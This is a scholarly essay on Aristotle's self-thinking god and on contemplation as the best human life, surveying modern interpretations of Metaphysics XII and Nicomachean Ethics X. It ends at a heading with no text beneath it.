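It is less clear how there can be many movers. Aristotle argues in the same chapter that there is only one heaven, because things that share a definition can be many only if they have matter, and the first mover has none. By this reasoning, each of the 55 movers without matter would have to be of a different kind, as Aquinas later said of the angels. De Filippo wrote in 1994 that nobody had satisfactorily explained how the movers could be the same in kind but different in number.

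### How the mover turns out to be alive

Nothing so far shows that the mover thinks. The cup of water does not think, and Plato gives no sign that the Form of the Good does, though people can know and desire it. Yet at 1072b14–30 Aristotle says the mover's life is like the best that we enjoy for a short time. The mover is always in this state, and its activity is also pleasure. He writes that it is marvellous if god is always as well off as we sometimes are, and more marvellous still if god is better off, which he says is the case.

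In *The ἀρχή as νοῦς and as the good*, Menn reconstructs Aristotle's argument from mover to god, which in outline runs as follows.

1. The mover has no matter.
2. The mover is an object of thought.
3. If an object of thought has no matter, it is the same as the knowledge of it.
4. So the mover is itself knowledge, or intellect (*nous*).
5. The activity of intellect is life.
6. So the mover is alive and, being eternal and best, is a god.

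Premise 3 depends on the theory of knowledge in *De Anima* III.4. Aristotle thinks that to know something is to have its form in the soul without its matter. The art of housebuilding, for example, is the form of a house without the bricks, and an actual house differs from this knowledge by having bricks. An object that never had any matter does not differ from the knowledge of it in this way.

Menn admits it is surprising that a Platonic Form of horse, if one existed apart from matter, would be a thinking being. He makes this easier to accept by taking god to be knowledge itself, existing on its own, rather than a soul that has knowledge. The form of a house is knowledge when it is in a builder's soul, but Aristotle still needs a reason to think that a form in nobody's soul is knowledge too.

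The passage fits so loosely into its chapter that Habibollahi, in *A Misplacement in Aristotle's Metaphysics XII*, thinks it originally stood at the end of XII.9. The mover's beauty is enough to explain why the heaven desires it. Aristotle does not mention thought, life or pleasure again when he sums up his findings at the end of XII.7, and the lines on either side of the passage connect well without it. Menn's reconstruction weakens this case by giving the passage a role where it stands. De Filippo makes a similar proposal, and Habibollahi replies that the inference from object of thought to thinker is not obvious enough for Aristotle to have left it unstated. But Aristotle leaves many steps unstated in this book.

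Wherever the passage belongs, it makes god's excellence consist in thinking. Bordt goes further in *Why Aristotle's God Is Not the Unmoved Mover*, arguing that Aristotle identifies the first substance with god as the activity of thinking, not in its role as a mover. On this reading, the activity does not consist in moving anything.

### The puzzles of XII.9

Aristotle asks in XII.9 what divine thought must be like if it is to be the most divine of things. If it thought of nothing, it would have no more dignity than someone asleep. If it did think, but its thinking depended on something else, its own nature would be only a capacity to think, and it would not be the best substance, because its value comes from thinking.

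Aristotle then asks what the divine intellect thinks about. It must think either of itself or of something else, and either always of the same thing or of different things at different times. The object matters, since thinking about some things would be absurd. So it thinks of what is most divine and precious, and it never changes, because any change would be for the worse and would already be a kind of motion. He adds that if it were only a capacity to think, continuous thinking would presumably tire it.

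Aristotle next denies that thinking is always valuable, since a person can think of the worst thing in the world, and some things are better not seen. So thinking cannot be the best of things merely because it is thinking. If divine thought were about something other than itself, that object would be more precious than the thought. Therefore it thinks of itself, and "its thinking is a thinking on thinking" (1074b33–35).

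One could argue that the object of thought need only be as good as the thinking, so two equally good gods might think about each other. Aristotle would probably reply that each would then owe its value to the other, and neither would be best. But his own solution faces a similar difficulty. If thinking gets its value from its object, and the object is that same thinking, it is hard to see where the value comes from.

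Aristotle himself raises two objections. The first is that knowledge, perception and opinion always seem to be about something else, and about themselves only incidentally. The second is that if thinking differs from being thought of, we can ask which of them makes divine thought good. He answers both by appealing to the identity of knowledge and its object. In the productive sciences, the knowledge is the essence of the product without its matter, and in the theoretical sciences it is the definition or the act of thinking. Where there is no matter, thinking and its object are one, so he sees no need to choose between them.

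The last puzzle is whether the object of divine thought has parts. If it did, divine thought would change as it passed from one part to another. Aristotle replies that whatever has no matter is indivisible. Human thought attains its good only over a whole period of time, but divine thought, which has itself as its object, has its good throughout eternity (1075a5–10).

### What divine thought contains

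Readers have often taken "thinking of thinking" to mean pure self-awareness, with god conscious of nothing but itself. The grammar allows this reading, but it leaves divine thought with very little value by Aristotle's own standard. God would be perfectly steady and independent, but would understand less than a geometer who understood one theorem, because god would have nothing to understand beyond its own awareness.

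Richard Norman rejected this reading in a 1969 article, which De Filippo (1995) discusses in *The "Thinking of Thinking" in Metaphysics Λ.9*. Norman started from the doctrine that an intellect is the same as what it thinks. When a pupil grasps what a triangle is, her intellect takes on the form of a triangle, and in this sense it "thinks itself". God likewise thinks some definite intelligible content and is identical with it. The value of divine thought would then be the value of understanding, and Norman held that God's thinking is the same kind as our abstract thought.

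De Filippo supports part of this in his earlier article, which distinguishes self-thinking from self-consciousness. Aristotle asks how we are aware that we see, but in his technical discussions of intellect he never asks how we know that we are thinking. Michael Wedin goes further, arguing that the mover cannot think anything in the first person and so cannot be conscious of itself.

If god's thought has content, the most generous view is that it includes the forms of everything. Aquinas, in his commentary on the *Metaphysics*, held that god knows all other things by knowing itself. This would make divine thought a complete science of the world and the most valuable understanding there could be. But Aristotle's text gives this view little support. He thinks some subjects are unworthy of god, and he denies that the object of god's thought has parts, so a defender must explain how the forms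 of horses, oaks and stars could make up one indivisible thought.

On Menn's account of premise 3, knowledge is the same as its object only when the object exists apart from matter, and the form of a horse does not. Aristotle compares such forms to snubness, which is always the shape of a nose. We also need perception or imagination to understand them, and god has neither. So if god's thought has any content, it is more likely to be something immaterial than the whole of biology.

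De Filippo agrees with Norman that god's thought is not mere self-awareness, but he denies that it is the same in kind as ours. Human intellect thinks itself whenever it thinks, but we can't call it a "thinking of thinking", because it is a capacity that we sometimes use and sometimes don't. If god were such a capacity, either its object would set it thinking, and god would not be the first cause, or it would produce the object from itself, and it would be thinking a fantasy. Aristotle avoids both outcomes by denying that god has any capacity, so that god's thinking is the activity of something that is already nothing but activity.

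On this reading, divine thought is best because it is complete and depends on nothing else, however much or little it understands. *Aristotle, Metaphysics Λ 9* (2026) also links self-thinking to the disappearance of a separate object of thought. De Filippo's view fits the order of the puzzles well, since Aristotle begins by worrying that god might be a mere capacity. But it explains less about what god understands than about how god thinks, and Aristotle never clearly says what god understands.

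### Whether humans and gods do the same thing

In the function argument, Aristotle looks for something peculiar to human beings, and in Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that the contemplative life is most proper to us. But the gods contemplate too, a difficulty that Reece presents as an argument.

1. If contemplation is proper to human beings, then only human beings can contemplate.
2. If divine beings can contemplate, then it is false that only human beings can.
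3. Divine beings can contemplate.
4. So contemplation is not proper to human beings.

Some scholars accept the conclusion. J. L. Ackrill inferred that the function argument must be about morally virtuous activity, which makes the praise of contemplation in Book X hard to explain. Thomas Nagel inferred that we live well as human beings only by transcending human life, which I.7 does not lead a reader to expect.

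Jennifer Whiting rejects premise 1. On her view, contemplation belongs to a set of intellectual and moral activities, and only the whole set is peculiar to us. Reece objects that if both kinds of activity are equally parts of our essence, it is hard to explain why Aristotle calls contemplation most proper to us and moral activity proper only in a secondary way. Richard Kraut takes "proper" to mean "not shared with lower forms of life". Reece thinks nobody would read the word this way except to solve this problem. That seems too harsh, because in I.7 Aristotle compares us only with plants and animals.

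Reece's own solution is that "contemplation" refers to two different activities. He applies a test from *De Anima*, by which activities differ in kind if their proper objects differ, but not merely because they use different organs. Humans inhale to smell and bloodless animals do not, but both are smelling because both perceive odours.

Reece argues that human contemplation is the exercise of theoretical wisdom, which combines a grasp of first principles with the ability to demonstrate conclusions from them. God has neither, in his view. A demonstration has several parts and requires the thinker to move from premises to conclusion, but god's thought has no parts and never changes. We grasp many first principles and need mental images to do so, while god thinks only of itself and has no images. He argues that the heavenly bodies cannot have theoretical wisdom either, because if thinking about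 god explained their unvarying motion, a change of thought would change that motion.

He finds a parallel in Aristotle's treatment of animals. Aristotle calls some animals courageous or practically wise, but only by analogy, so he can still say that these virtues belong to humans alone.

Kraut had already raised two objections to this kind of solution. The first is that if we could engage in god's superior contemplation, Aristotle would have to advise us against it, since it would not be peculiar to us. Reece convincingly answers that god *is* its contemplation, so we could engage in it only by becoming god, and then we would no longer exist to benefit.

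Kraut's second objection is that moral activity is more distinctively human than contemplation, since gods and humans at least use the same faculty when they contemplate. Reece denies that they share a faculty. If he is right, both activities are peculiar to humans, but that alone cannot show which is better.

The passages that compare the two lives do not settle whether god's activity differs in type from ours. In XII.7 Aristotle first allows that god is always as well off as we sometimes are, and then says that god is better off than that, so the difference is not just one of duration. Reece concludes that god's activity is of a better type and therefore distinct from ours, but a better activity need not be of a different type. An excellent lyre-player plays better than a beginner, though both are playing the lyre. Reece's strongest evidence is the account of demonstration, since an activity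 that moves from premises to conclusions is unlikely to be a lesser amount of one that cannot move at all.

### What becomes of a single scale

If Norman is right, humans and god could stand on one scale of intellect. God would always have the full understanding that we have only in part and for a while. There might be room in between for other thinkers, who would be closer to god than we are because they understood more and for longer.

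If Reece or De Filippo is right, this picture fails. Suppose someone could demonstrate every theorem in geometry in an afternoon. She would be a much better geometer than Euclid but no closer to doing what god does, because god demonstrates nothing. A scale based on the number or speed of proofs would put god at the bottom. Aristotle's remark that thinking may have the worst of objects counts against such a scale on any reading, since more thinking is better only if its object is worth thinking about.

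This affects the sentence in *Nicomachean Ethics* X.8 that seemed to describe a scale with no upper limit, on which more contemplation means more happiness. Reece takes the sentence to be about human happiness alone. His reading is somewhat strained, because Aristotle compares gods, humans and animals in the lines just before that sentence. But Aristotle also says there that humans are happy so far as they have "some semblance" of the divine activity. Aristotle can rank god's life above ours because ours resembles it, without supposing that enough of our activity would add up to god's.

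### A god who needs nothing

God is far above us but wants nothing from us. In XII.7 Aristotle says that god is an end that action aims at, not a being that the action benefits (1072b1–3), so the heaven turns for god's sake without making god better off.

Aristotle makes the same point about human conduct at the end of the *Eudemian Ethics* (VIII.3, 1249b9–21). He writes that god rules as the end for which practical wisdom gives orders, not by giving orders. He compares god to health, which is the reason a doctor prescribes exercise but does not itself prescribe anything. By his standard, the best choice of goods such as wealth and friends is the one that most promotes the contemplation of god, and having too much or too little of them is bad when it hinders us from serving and contemplating god. Since god, as Aristotle says, needs nothing, serving god cannot mean supplying god with anything.

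Aristotle can say that everything depends on god without saying that god commands anything. At the end of *Metaphysics* XII, he compares god to a general and closes the book with a line from Homer, "let one be the ruler", which seems to imply that god gives orders. But the comparison is about dependence, and he uses Homer's line against people who posit several unconnected first principles.

*Aristotle, Metaphysics Λ 9* describes the self-thinking principle as not wholly an end in itself, because it is also the origin of eternal motion and therefore the moving and efficient principle of all things. Bordt's account, by contrast, limits god's activity to thinking. In both accounts, god does not depend on what it moves.

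A god of this kind has no reason to displace anyone. It has no size, so it takes up no room, and it uses no food or materials. It could not gain from our disappearance either, because gaining would be a change, and Aristotle says that it cannot change. In his eternal universe, the highest being has always existed alongside plants, fish and humans.

God's completeness explains this better than its rank does. A thinker could be far superior to us and still need land or fuel, and it might then have a motive to take ours. Aristotle's account of god would not show that such a thinker was entitled to take them, because god's superiority gives rise to no demands. But the account would not give the thinker a reason to spare us either, since god does not know that we exist if it thinks only of itself.

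## Contemplation as the best human life

Aristotle also uses god's activity to measure human lives. In *Nicomachean Ethics* X.7–8 he argues that contemplation is the best human activity and that the life organized around it is the happiest. In X.6 he dismisses the life of amusement, because it would be childish to work hard all one's life for the sake of play. This leaves two of the three lives he listed in Book I, the political and the philosophical.

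### The arguments of X.7

Aristotle first claims that happiness should be activity in accordance with the highest virtue, the virtue of the best thing in us (1177a12–21). He says that reason is the best thing in us and that its objects are the best things we can know. The translation *Contemplation is the highest good* adds in brackets that these objects are whatever is good, noble or beautiful. That is too broad for the argument, because a brave deed is noble, and practical wisdom is also an excellence of reason. Contemplation ranks first only if its objects are better than human affairs, so the argument depends on VI.7, where Aristotle ranks the heavens above man.

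However, we do not always understand better objects more fully. Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, cites a passage from *Parts of Animals* I.5 in which Aristotle compares our knowledge of the heavens to a half-glimpse of someone we love, which delights us more than a leisurely look at other things. But our knowledge of plants and animals, Aristotle says, is more certain and complete.

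Aristotle next says that we can contemplate more continuously than we can do anything else (1177a21–22). This is more plausible as a comparison with other virtuous activities than as a claim about stamina, which looks false, since a weaver can work for longer than most people can follow a difficult proof. Unlike someone contemplating, a brave person has to wait for danger, and a generous person needs someone to give to. Contemplation also lacks the built-in end that building a house has, so it could always go on.

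Aristotle also calls contemplation the most pleasant of virtuous activities, and expects people who know to spend their time more pleasantly than people still inquiring (1177a22–27). But some people enjoy the search more than the result. Aristotle would answer that the truly pleasant is what the good person enjoys (X.5). However, anyone who doubts that contemplation is best can also doubt that the philosopher is the right judge of pleasures.

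The argument from self-sufficiency (1177a27–b1) is that a just person needs other people to treat justly, while a wise person can contemplate alone, though perhaps better with colleagues. Brown (2022), in *Self-sufficiency in Aristotle*, distinguishes this from the account in I.7, where Aristotle means what is enough for a person together with parents, children, wife, friends and fellow citizens, not for a solitary person. A self-sufficient good in that sense makes life lack nothing, which is different from being able to do without company. Being able to do an activity alone, as with patience but not chess, does not make it better.

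Contemplation "alone would seem to be loved for its own sake", Aristotle continues, because nothing comes of it apart from the contemplating (1177b1–4). He means that we want contemplation for nothing further, not that we value nothing else for itself, since he said in X.6 that noble deeds are desirable for their own sake. He counts this in contemplation's favor because he assumes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that if we want one thing for the sake of another, the other is better. Plato, by contrast, puts justice in the best class of goods in *Republic* II, those we want both for themselves and for their results. Aristotle's assumption is reasonable when we compare a bridle with riding, but it does not follow that being useful makes an activity worse, since contemplating a theorem would be worth no less if the theorem turned out to help engineers.

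Aristotle's last argument in this series is about leisure (1177b4–26). We are busy to have leisure, and we make war to have peace. A man who turned his friends into enemies to have battles would seem a murderer. Political action also aims at something beyond itself, such as honour or the happiness of the citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the point by describing ethical activities as remedial, needed when something has gone wrong or might. This is a good reason not to make politics or war the final purpose of a life, because both aim at a condition in which we would need them less. But some ethical acts, such as being good company at dinner, are not remedial.

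Together, these arguments make a fair case for preferring the philosopher's life to the politician's, but they give much weaker support to the claim that happiness consists only of contemplation.

### Gods, animals and the extent of happiness

In X.8 Aristotle argues that the gods only contemplate, because action and production are beneath them (1178b8–23). He concludes that the human activity most like theirs is the happiest.

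The argument's weak point is the step from gods to humans. Courage would be absurd in a god because nothing can hurt a god. This shows that courage, like medicine, meets a need that gods do not have, but not that courage is second-rate for humans, who do have that need.

Aristotle next argues that the other animals have no share in happiness because they have no share in contemplation (1178b24–32). He concludes that happiness extends "just so far as contemplation does". Those who contemplate more fully are more truly happy, and they are happy because of the contemplation, which is "in itself precious".

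No other text in Aristotle gives stronger support for grading lives by intellect. Aristotle compares gods, humans and animals by a single measure, and he denies that happiness merely happens to accompany contemplation. In X.6 he extends the comparison to individuals: the activity of the better of two men is superior and has more of the nature of happiness. Read plainly, these sentences imply that a being that contemplated more fully than we do would be happier. Aristotle accepts this for the gods, and he gives no reason here for limiting it to them.

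Read strictly, though, the sentence about the extent of happiness contradicts the opening of the same chapter, where Aristotle calls the life of moral virtue happy "in a secondary degree" (1178a9). If happiness stopped where contemplation stops, a just statesman who never contemplated would, like an animal, not be happy at all. We could count the statesman's thinking as contemplation, but Aristotle has spent X.7 contrasting the two. The sentence may concern only perfect happiness, or the statesman may be happy because his activity somehow resembles contemplation.

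Aristotle also holds that animals cannot be happy, though he does not deny that things can go well for them. In X.5 he says that each animal has its own function and its own pleasure, and he quotes Heraclitus's remark that donkeys would rather have sweepings than gold.

### The dispute over "best and most complete"

Scholars disagree about how X.7–8 fits with the rest of the work, which is mostly about moral virtue. The terms of the dispute go back to Hardie, who distinguished two ways in which a life can have a single end. A dominant end is one object that a person values above everything else, as Disraeli did political success. An inclusive end is an orderly plan for achieving many things the person wants, giving some priority over others. Hardie thought that Aristotle confused the two, sometimes moving tentatively towards an inclusive end but explicitly making philosophy the dominant one.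 Hardie considered this explicit doctrine mistaken because giving up all other goods for one is too great a sacrifice "even for philosophy".

Richard Kraut defends the intellectualist reading, on which perfect happiness consists in contemplation alone. J. L. Ackrill, in a 1974 lecture, defended the inclusivist reading, on which happiness consists of all the goods we value for themselves. Both sides appeal to the end of the function argument, where Aristotle adds that if there are several virtues, the activity must accord with "the best and most complete" (1098a16–18).

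The Greek for "most complete" is *teleiotate*, from *telos*, "end", and it can also mean "most final". Intellectualists favour "most final" because earlier in I.7 Aristotle calls one end more *teleios* than another if we choose it less for the sake of other things (1097a30–34). By that standard the most final virtue is theoretical wisdom, which we exercise in contemplation. Inclusivists reply that Aristotle uses the same adjective a few words later in "a complete life", where it seems to mean that nothing is missing.

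Inclusivists also rely on 1097b16–20, where Aristotle says that happiness is the most desirable of all things and is not counted as one good among others. If it were, adding even the smallest good would make it more desirable. In X.2 he endorses a similar test, which Plato had used against the view that pleasure is the good. On this test, nothing can be the good if adding something else good in itself makes it more desirable. Contemplation appears to fail, since contemplation with friends is surely more desirable than contemplation without them. According to Verhaegh's *Contemplation and Politics in the Life of the Aristotelian Philosopher* (2002), Kraut himself allows that of two lives with equal contemplation, the one with more morally virtuous activity is happier. It is hard to see how he can grant this and still hold that happiness consists in contemplation alone.

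Ackrill also argues that because the human function in I.7 includes the activity of the part of the soul that obeys reason, the function argument should lead to the exercise of all the virtues, not to an intellectualist definition.

Baker (2021), in *A Monistic Conclusion to Aristotle's Ergon Argument*, answers this objection by taking a thing's function to be what it achieves. His version of the argument runs roughly as follows.

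1. The human good is the best thing a human being can achieve.
2. The characteristic human achievement is rational activity.
3. An excellent achievement of this kind is rational activity in accordance with virtue.
4. If one virtue is the best, the best achievement is activity in accordance with that virtue.
5. So the human good is activity in accordance with the best virtue, over a complete life.

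Baker compares the human being to a poet, whose characteristic achievement is a poem. An excellent lyric is an excellent achievement, but Aristotle ranks tragedy above epic in the *Poetics*, and Baker takes him to regard it as the best genre. So a poet's *best* achievement is an excellent tragedy, which does not also have to be a lyric or a comedy. Similarly, contemplation can be the best human achievement without involving the part of the soul that obeys reason.

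This removes Ackrill's objection by showing that the intellectualist conclusion can follow. The comparison is less helpful when we ask how to live, because happiness requires a complete life, which is more like a poet's career than a single poem. Each poem belongs to a genre, but a poet may write in several, and a poet whose best work is a tragedy would not necessarily have had a better career by writing only tragedies.

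Baker does not think that I.7 proves the intellectualist reading. He says that we can identify the best virtue only after reading Book X, and that it might have turned out to be a single virtue with all the others as parts. He finds such a virtue in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where Aristotle calls it "nobility-and-goodness" (*kalokagathia*). Ducu (2010), in *Rolul argumentului funcţiei în etica aristotelică*, goes further and holds that the function argument is only a preparatory step that supports neither side. Ducu is probably right, since Aristotle calls the result an outline. If so, the dispute has to be decided mainly from X.7–8.

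### Two levels of happiness

Few scholars now take those chapters to mean that a philosopher can do without moral virtue. Roche (2019), in *The Practical Life, the Contemplative Life, and the Perfect Eudaimonia*, finds a moderate intellectualism in Kraut and Gabriel Richardson Lear. On this view, the philosopher has the moral virtues and values them for themselves, but does not count exercising them as part of his happiness. A life devoted to the moral virtues still counts as happy, because it makes excellent use of reason. Kraut thinks moral virtue promotes contemplation, while Lear thinks it approximates contemplation. A just person who judges correctly what to do grasps a truth, as a philosopher does, though it is a truth about a changeable human matter.

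Lear's proposal would explain how the statesman can be happy in a secondary degree. Roche objects that the *Ethics* contains little sign of it, and that just acts would then derive their value from contemplation, though Aristotle says they are valuable in themselves. He also objects that crafts involve reason and truth, so a shoemaker's work should approximate contemplation as well, yet Aristotle denies in the *Politics* that craftsmen can be happy. Lear could cite X.8, where Aristotle does explain human happiness by likeness, but the likeness he mentions there is between our contemplation and the gods', not between justice and contemplation.

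Roche thinks that the philosopher's happiness includes moral activity. He relies on 1178b5–7, where Aristotle says that the philosopher, as a human being who lives with others, chooses to do virtuous acts. Roche takes the life that is happy in a secondary way to be specifically that of a good politician, who practises the virtues on a grand scale and needs wealth, power and allies to do it. The philosopher practises them in private, among family and friends. This reading explains how Aristotle can rank the philosopher's life above the politician's for its leisure without implying that the philosopher's life lacks justice. It also fits Aristotle's remark a little later that private persons do decent acts no less than despots, and perhaps more (1179a6–8).

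Baker prefers to speak of grades of happiness. God's activity is the primary case, a lifetime of human contemplation comes next, and a lifetime of justice after that. He compares happiness to health, which we define by the best case although a doctor must often settle for less. He admits it is an odd consequence that a just person might attain happiness without attaining the human good. But his view takes seriously both what X.8 says about secondary happiness and the tie it draws between happiness and contemplation.

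Baker also claims that the human good is good absolutely, not only good for human beings. His evidence is Aristotle's ranking of wisdom above practical wisdom in VI.7, though that ranking may be one of honour. If Baker is right, the human good and god's activity belong on one scale of goodness. Even on his view, the definition in I.7 is of the best thing *human beings* can achieve.

### The neighbour who calls for help

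Suppose a philosopher has just found a proof and is going through it with full attention, so that she is no longer inquiring but contemplating. If she hears a neighbour call for help and answers, she interrupts the best activity there is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars take X.7–8 to mean that we should be prepared to act unethically, if necessary, to contemplate as much as possible. On that reading, a philosopher whose neighbour needs help should stay at her desk. John Cooper once held a less drastic view, though Roche reports that he later abandoned it. Cooper's philosopher would do what a virtuous person does, but without caring about it as a virtuous person would. She might go to help, perhaps because being on good terms with her neighbours is useful.

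Kraut's philosopher has the moral virtues, so she answers a call for help because helping is worth doing for itself. On this account, her helping fits with a life aimed at contemplation because moral virtue promotes contemplation. It is easier to study in a place where people help each other. This is a good reason to become the sort of person who helps, but it may not be a reason to answer this particular call, which might take an afternoon away from her thinking and gain her nothing. Kraut would then have to rely on the value she sees in the act itself, and concede that she gives up some happiness for it.

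Lear's account reduces the loss in leaving contemplation to help a neighbour, since helping well is itself a lesser likeness of contemplation. But it does not explain why someone engaged in the best activity should leave it for a likeness. The reason has to come from the circumstances, since one can return to a proof tomorrow, but by then it may be too late to help the neighbour.

For an inclusivist, helping is part of the philosopher's own happiness, but this does not settle what she should do either. She cannot help and contemplate at once, and an inclusivist who thought contemplation worth more than any amount of kindness would have to tell her to stay and contemplate. An inclusivist therefore has to rank the goods that make up happiness as well as list them. Roche's reading gives the simplest answer, which is that the philosopher should help, because she is a human being living among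 others and helping a neighbour is the kind of private virtuous act that belongs to her life.

Aristotle assigns such decisions to practical wisdom. In VI.13 he denies that practical wisdom has authority over theoretical wisdom, any more than medicine has authority over health (1145a6–11). Practical wisdom gives orders for the sake of theoretical wisdom, not to it. To think otherwise would be like saying that politics rules the gods because it gives orders about everything in the city.

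Hardie takes this to mean that philosophy should be safe from political interference, and he rejects that claim. He argues that a city may have to order an astronomer to leave his observatory, if only to preserve the conditions in which astronomy can continue. But Aristotle's comparison with medicine allows for this. A doctor can order a patient out of bed without deciding what health is. Similarly, practical wisdom can settle whether a philosopher should stop working on a proof, but not whether the proof is valid.

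The words "for its sake" give the intellectualist some support, because they make wisdom the end that practical wisdom serves. But Aristotle does not say in VI.13 that *every* command of practical wisdom is for the sake of contemplation. A philosopher can help her neighbour for the neighbour's sake and still arrange most of her days so that she has time to contemplate.

### Best activity and most activity

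Kraut thinks Aristotle wants us to contemplate as much as we can. According to Verhaegh, Kraut holds that a person must contemplate for a certain length of time to be happy at all, and that beyond this threshold more contemplation always means more happiness. On this view, ten years as a philosopher would make a happier life than thirty as a politician. Kraut's main evidence is the sentence at 1178b28–32. Some translators write "the more contemplation, the more happiness", which favours his view by suggesting a quantity. The Greek means only that those to whom contemplating belongs *more* are happier, and "more" could refer to the quality of contemplation as well as its duration.

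Verhaegh accepts the threshold but rejects the rest. In context, Aristotle is comparing gods, humans and animals, not measuring how long someone contemplates. If the model is a god who contemplates forever, a few extra years bring us no closer to it, just as lengthening a line slightly does not make it more like an infinite one. Verhaegh argues that Aristotle sets a minimum when he asks for a complete life. A philosopher who has met it can spend time on politics without becoming less happy, and she uses practical wisdom to decide when to contemplate and when to engage in politics.

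Verhaegh is right about the hours, but he goes too far in denying that happiness comes in degrees among people who have passed the threshold. Aristotle says in X.7 that the wiser a person is, the better she can contemplate, and he urges us to live by the best thing in us as far as we can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also infers that someone who divided his time between politics and philosophy would live better than Aristotle's politician but worse than his philosopher. So Aristotle probably thinks that a life is better when contemplation has a larger and finer place in it, though this ranking of lives is not an instruction to contemplate whenever possible.

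To get that instruction, we would need the further premise that a person should always choose the act that leads to the most contemplation. Aristotle does not state it, and some of what he says counts against it. In X.3 he reports the view that pleasures may be desirable but not from every source, as wealth is desirable but not as the reward of betrayal. In III.1 he goes further and says there are some acts we should die rather than commit. His example, which Hardie mentions, is Alcmaeon, who killed his mother when threatened and whose excuse Aristotle finds absurd. Death ends a human being's contemplation, at least in the life that the *Ethics* is about. So someone who ought to die rather than kill his mother ought to give up all the contemplation he could still have had, even though the premise would require him to kill her.

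The intellectualist reading also does not make contemplation a measure of other people's worth. Hardie describes Aristotle's doctrine as primarily about the individual's pursuit of his own good. When Aristotle says in I.2 that it is finer to achieve the good for a city than for one person, Hardie takes him to mean only that if it is good for Smith to be happy, it is better still if Brown and Robinson are happy too. A philosopher's life may be happier than that of a neighbour who cannot follow the simplest proof, but she has as much reason to help him as she would if he could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this with Aristotle's discussion of self-love in IX.8. He approves of self-love only when it makes a person a good citizen, so he must think that other citizens' claims to proper treatment are valid in themselves.

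The ranking affects other people when a city adopts contemplation as its goal. Hardie pictures Aristotle's statesman as a foreman whose workmen are all building an observatory so that a wise man can look at the stars. The builders may have no time to look themselves. But we would need a premise about who may use whom to conclude that they exist for the wise man's benefit. Aristotle seems to assume such a premise in X.6, when he remarks that nobody gives a slave a share in happiness, but he does not argue for it there.

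## The self as intellect and the call to become immortal

Near the end of *Nicomachean Ethics* X.7 (1177b26–1178a8), Aristotle responds to the objection that a life of contemplation is too high for human beings. He agrees that it is more than human, but tells us to live it anyway.

### The passage in X.7

Aristotle writes in Book 10 that a person lives the contemplative life insofar as something divine is present in him, not insofar as he is human. This divine element is intellect, and its activity surpasses the exercise of the moral virtues by as much as intellect surpasses our composite nature of body and soul. Aristotle says we should "make ourselves immortal" as much as we can, and he rejects some people's advice that human beings, being mortal, should keep their thoughts on human and mortal matters. He thinks we should do our utmost to live by the best thing in us, which is small in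 bulk but surpasses everything else in power and worth.

Aristotle then adds that each of us would seem to *be* intellect, since it is the authoritative and better part of a person, and that it would be strange to choose the life of something else over one's own. What is proper to a thing is by nature best and most pleasant for it. So the life of intellect is best and most pleasant for a human being, "if indeed understanding is most of all what a human being is".

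Aristotle first denies that we live the contemplative life as human beings, then recommends it because of what a human being is. These claims are consistent only if "human" refers to the whole composite in the first and to its best part in the second. The recommendation therefore depends on identifying the person with that part. His reason for doing so, that this part is the best and is in control, is weak by itself. An inn is not identical to its kitchen, even if the kitchen is its best part and the cook gives all the orders.

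"Make ourselves immortal" translates the Greek verb *athanatizein*. Aristotle must mean a way of living rather than living for ever, because in III.2 he gives immortality as an example of something we can wish for but cannot choose. An astronomer who spends an hour thinking through her explanation of eclipses spends that hour doing something like what god always does.

### Plato on becoming like god

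Aristotle had a model for this exhortation in Plato. In the *Theaetetus* (176a–b), Socrates says that mortal life will always contain evils, so we should escape from earth to the gods as quickly as we can. We escape by becoming as much like god as possible, which means becoming just and holy, with wisdom. In the *Timaeus* (90a–d), Plato describes the rational soul as a guardian spirit that lives in the head and raises us towards heaven, as though we were plants rooted in the sky. He says that people make themselves mortal by attending to their mortal part, but become as immortal as a human being can by exercising their intellect, above all in astronomy and mathematics. The course outline *David Sedley, 'The Ideal of Godlikeness', from Plato2* reports Sedley's suggestion that Aristotle had these pages in mind when he wrote X.7–8.

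In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates says that god is perfectly just and that nothing is more like god than a just human being. Aristotle's gods have no use for justice, so acting justly cannot make us like them, and Aristotle keeps only the intellectual half of Plato's ideal of becoming like god. Scholars disagree about what Socrates is recommending. According to *What Does It Mean, To Become Like God?* (Drefcinski 2014), Sedley takes it to be a life of contemplation, while Julia Annas takes Socrates to mean only that virtue is sufficient for happiness. Drefcinski thinks Socrates recommends both moral virtue and contemplation, in order to escape the cycle of rebirth.

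Belief in rebirth makes the idea of becoming like god easier to welcome. If my soul existed before my body and will outlive it, becoming godlike restores me to what I originally was, and I lose nothing by leaving the body behind. Aristotle defines the soul as the form of a living body, so he cannot simply assume that it exists before and after the body.

### The part and the whole

A few lines after telling us that we are intellect, Aristotle says at the start of X.8 that the human virtues are those of our composite nature. Moral virtue belongs to this composite because it is bound up with feelings and some of it seems to arise from the body. In *Book 10* he calls the happiness of intellect "separate" but declines to explain this, because a precise account would go beyond his purpose. The philosopher is human and lives with other people, so he also needs whatever helps him to live a human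 life. If each of us were only an intellect, these needs would belong to something attached to us rather than to us.

Aristotle identifies the person with intellect more cautiously in his discussion of friendship. In *Book 9*, chapter 4, he says that intellect seems to be what each of us is, "or what each of us is most of all". He gives three reasons in chapter 8. We identify a city, or any other organized whole, above all with its most authoritative part, and he thinks we should do the same with a person. We call people self-controlled when their intellect rules them, which assumes that the intellect is the person. And we regard what people do with reason as most truly their own acts.

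The comparison with a city supports the claim that a person is "most of all" intellect, but not the claim that a person is simply identical with intellect. When the assembly at Athens votes for war, Athens goes to war. But if the members of the assembly sailed away and left everyone else behind, they would not be the whole of Athens.

Aristotle's other two reasons concern the intellect that governs action, whereas X.7 is about contemplation. In *On the Soul* III.9, he says that contemplative intellect never thinks about what to do or what to pursue or avoid. A man who masters his temper shows that practical reason governs him, but this gives him no reason to identify himself with the power by which he understands eclipses. Aristotle could reply that we have one intellect with two uses, since in III.10 he distinguishes practical from contemplative intellect by their ends. But then the self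 would be intellect in both uses, and a life that neglected the practical use would neglect part of what we most of all are.

The cautious version also fits X.8 better. On that version, a person is a composite, and how well her life goes depends chiefly on her intellect, as a city's fortunes depend chiefly on its government. Feeding her body and helping her friends are still her own concerns.

### The intellect that survives death

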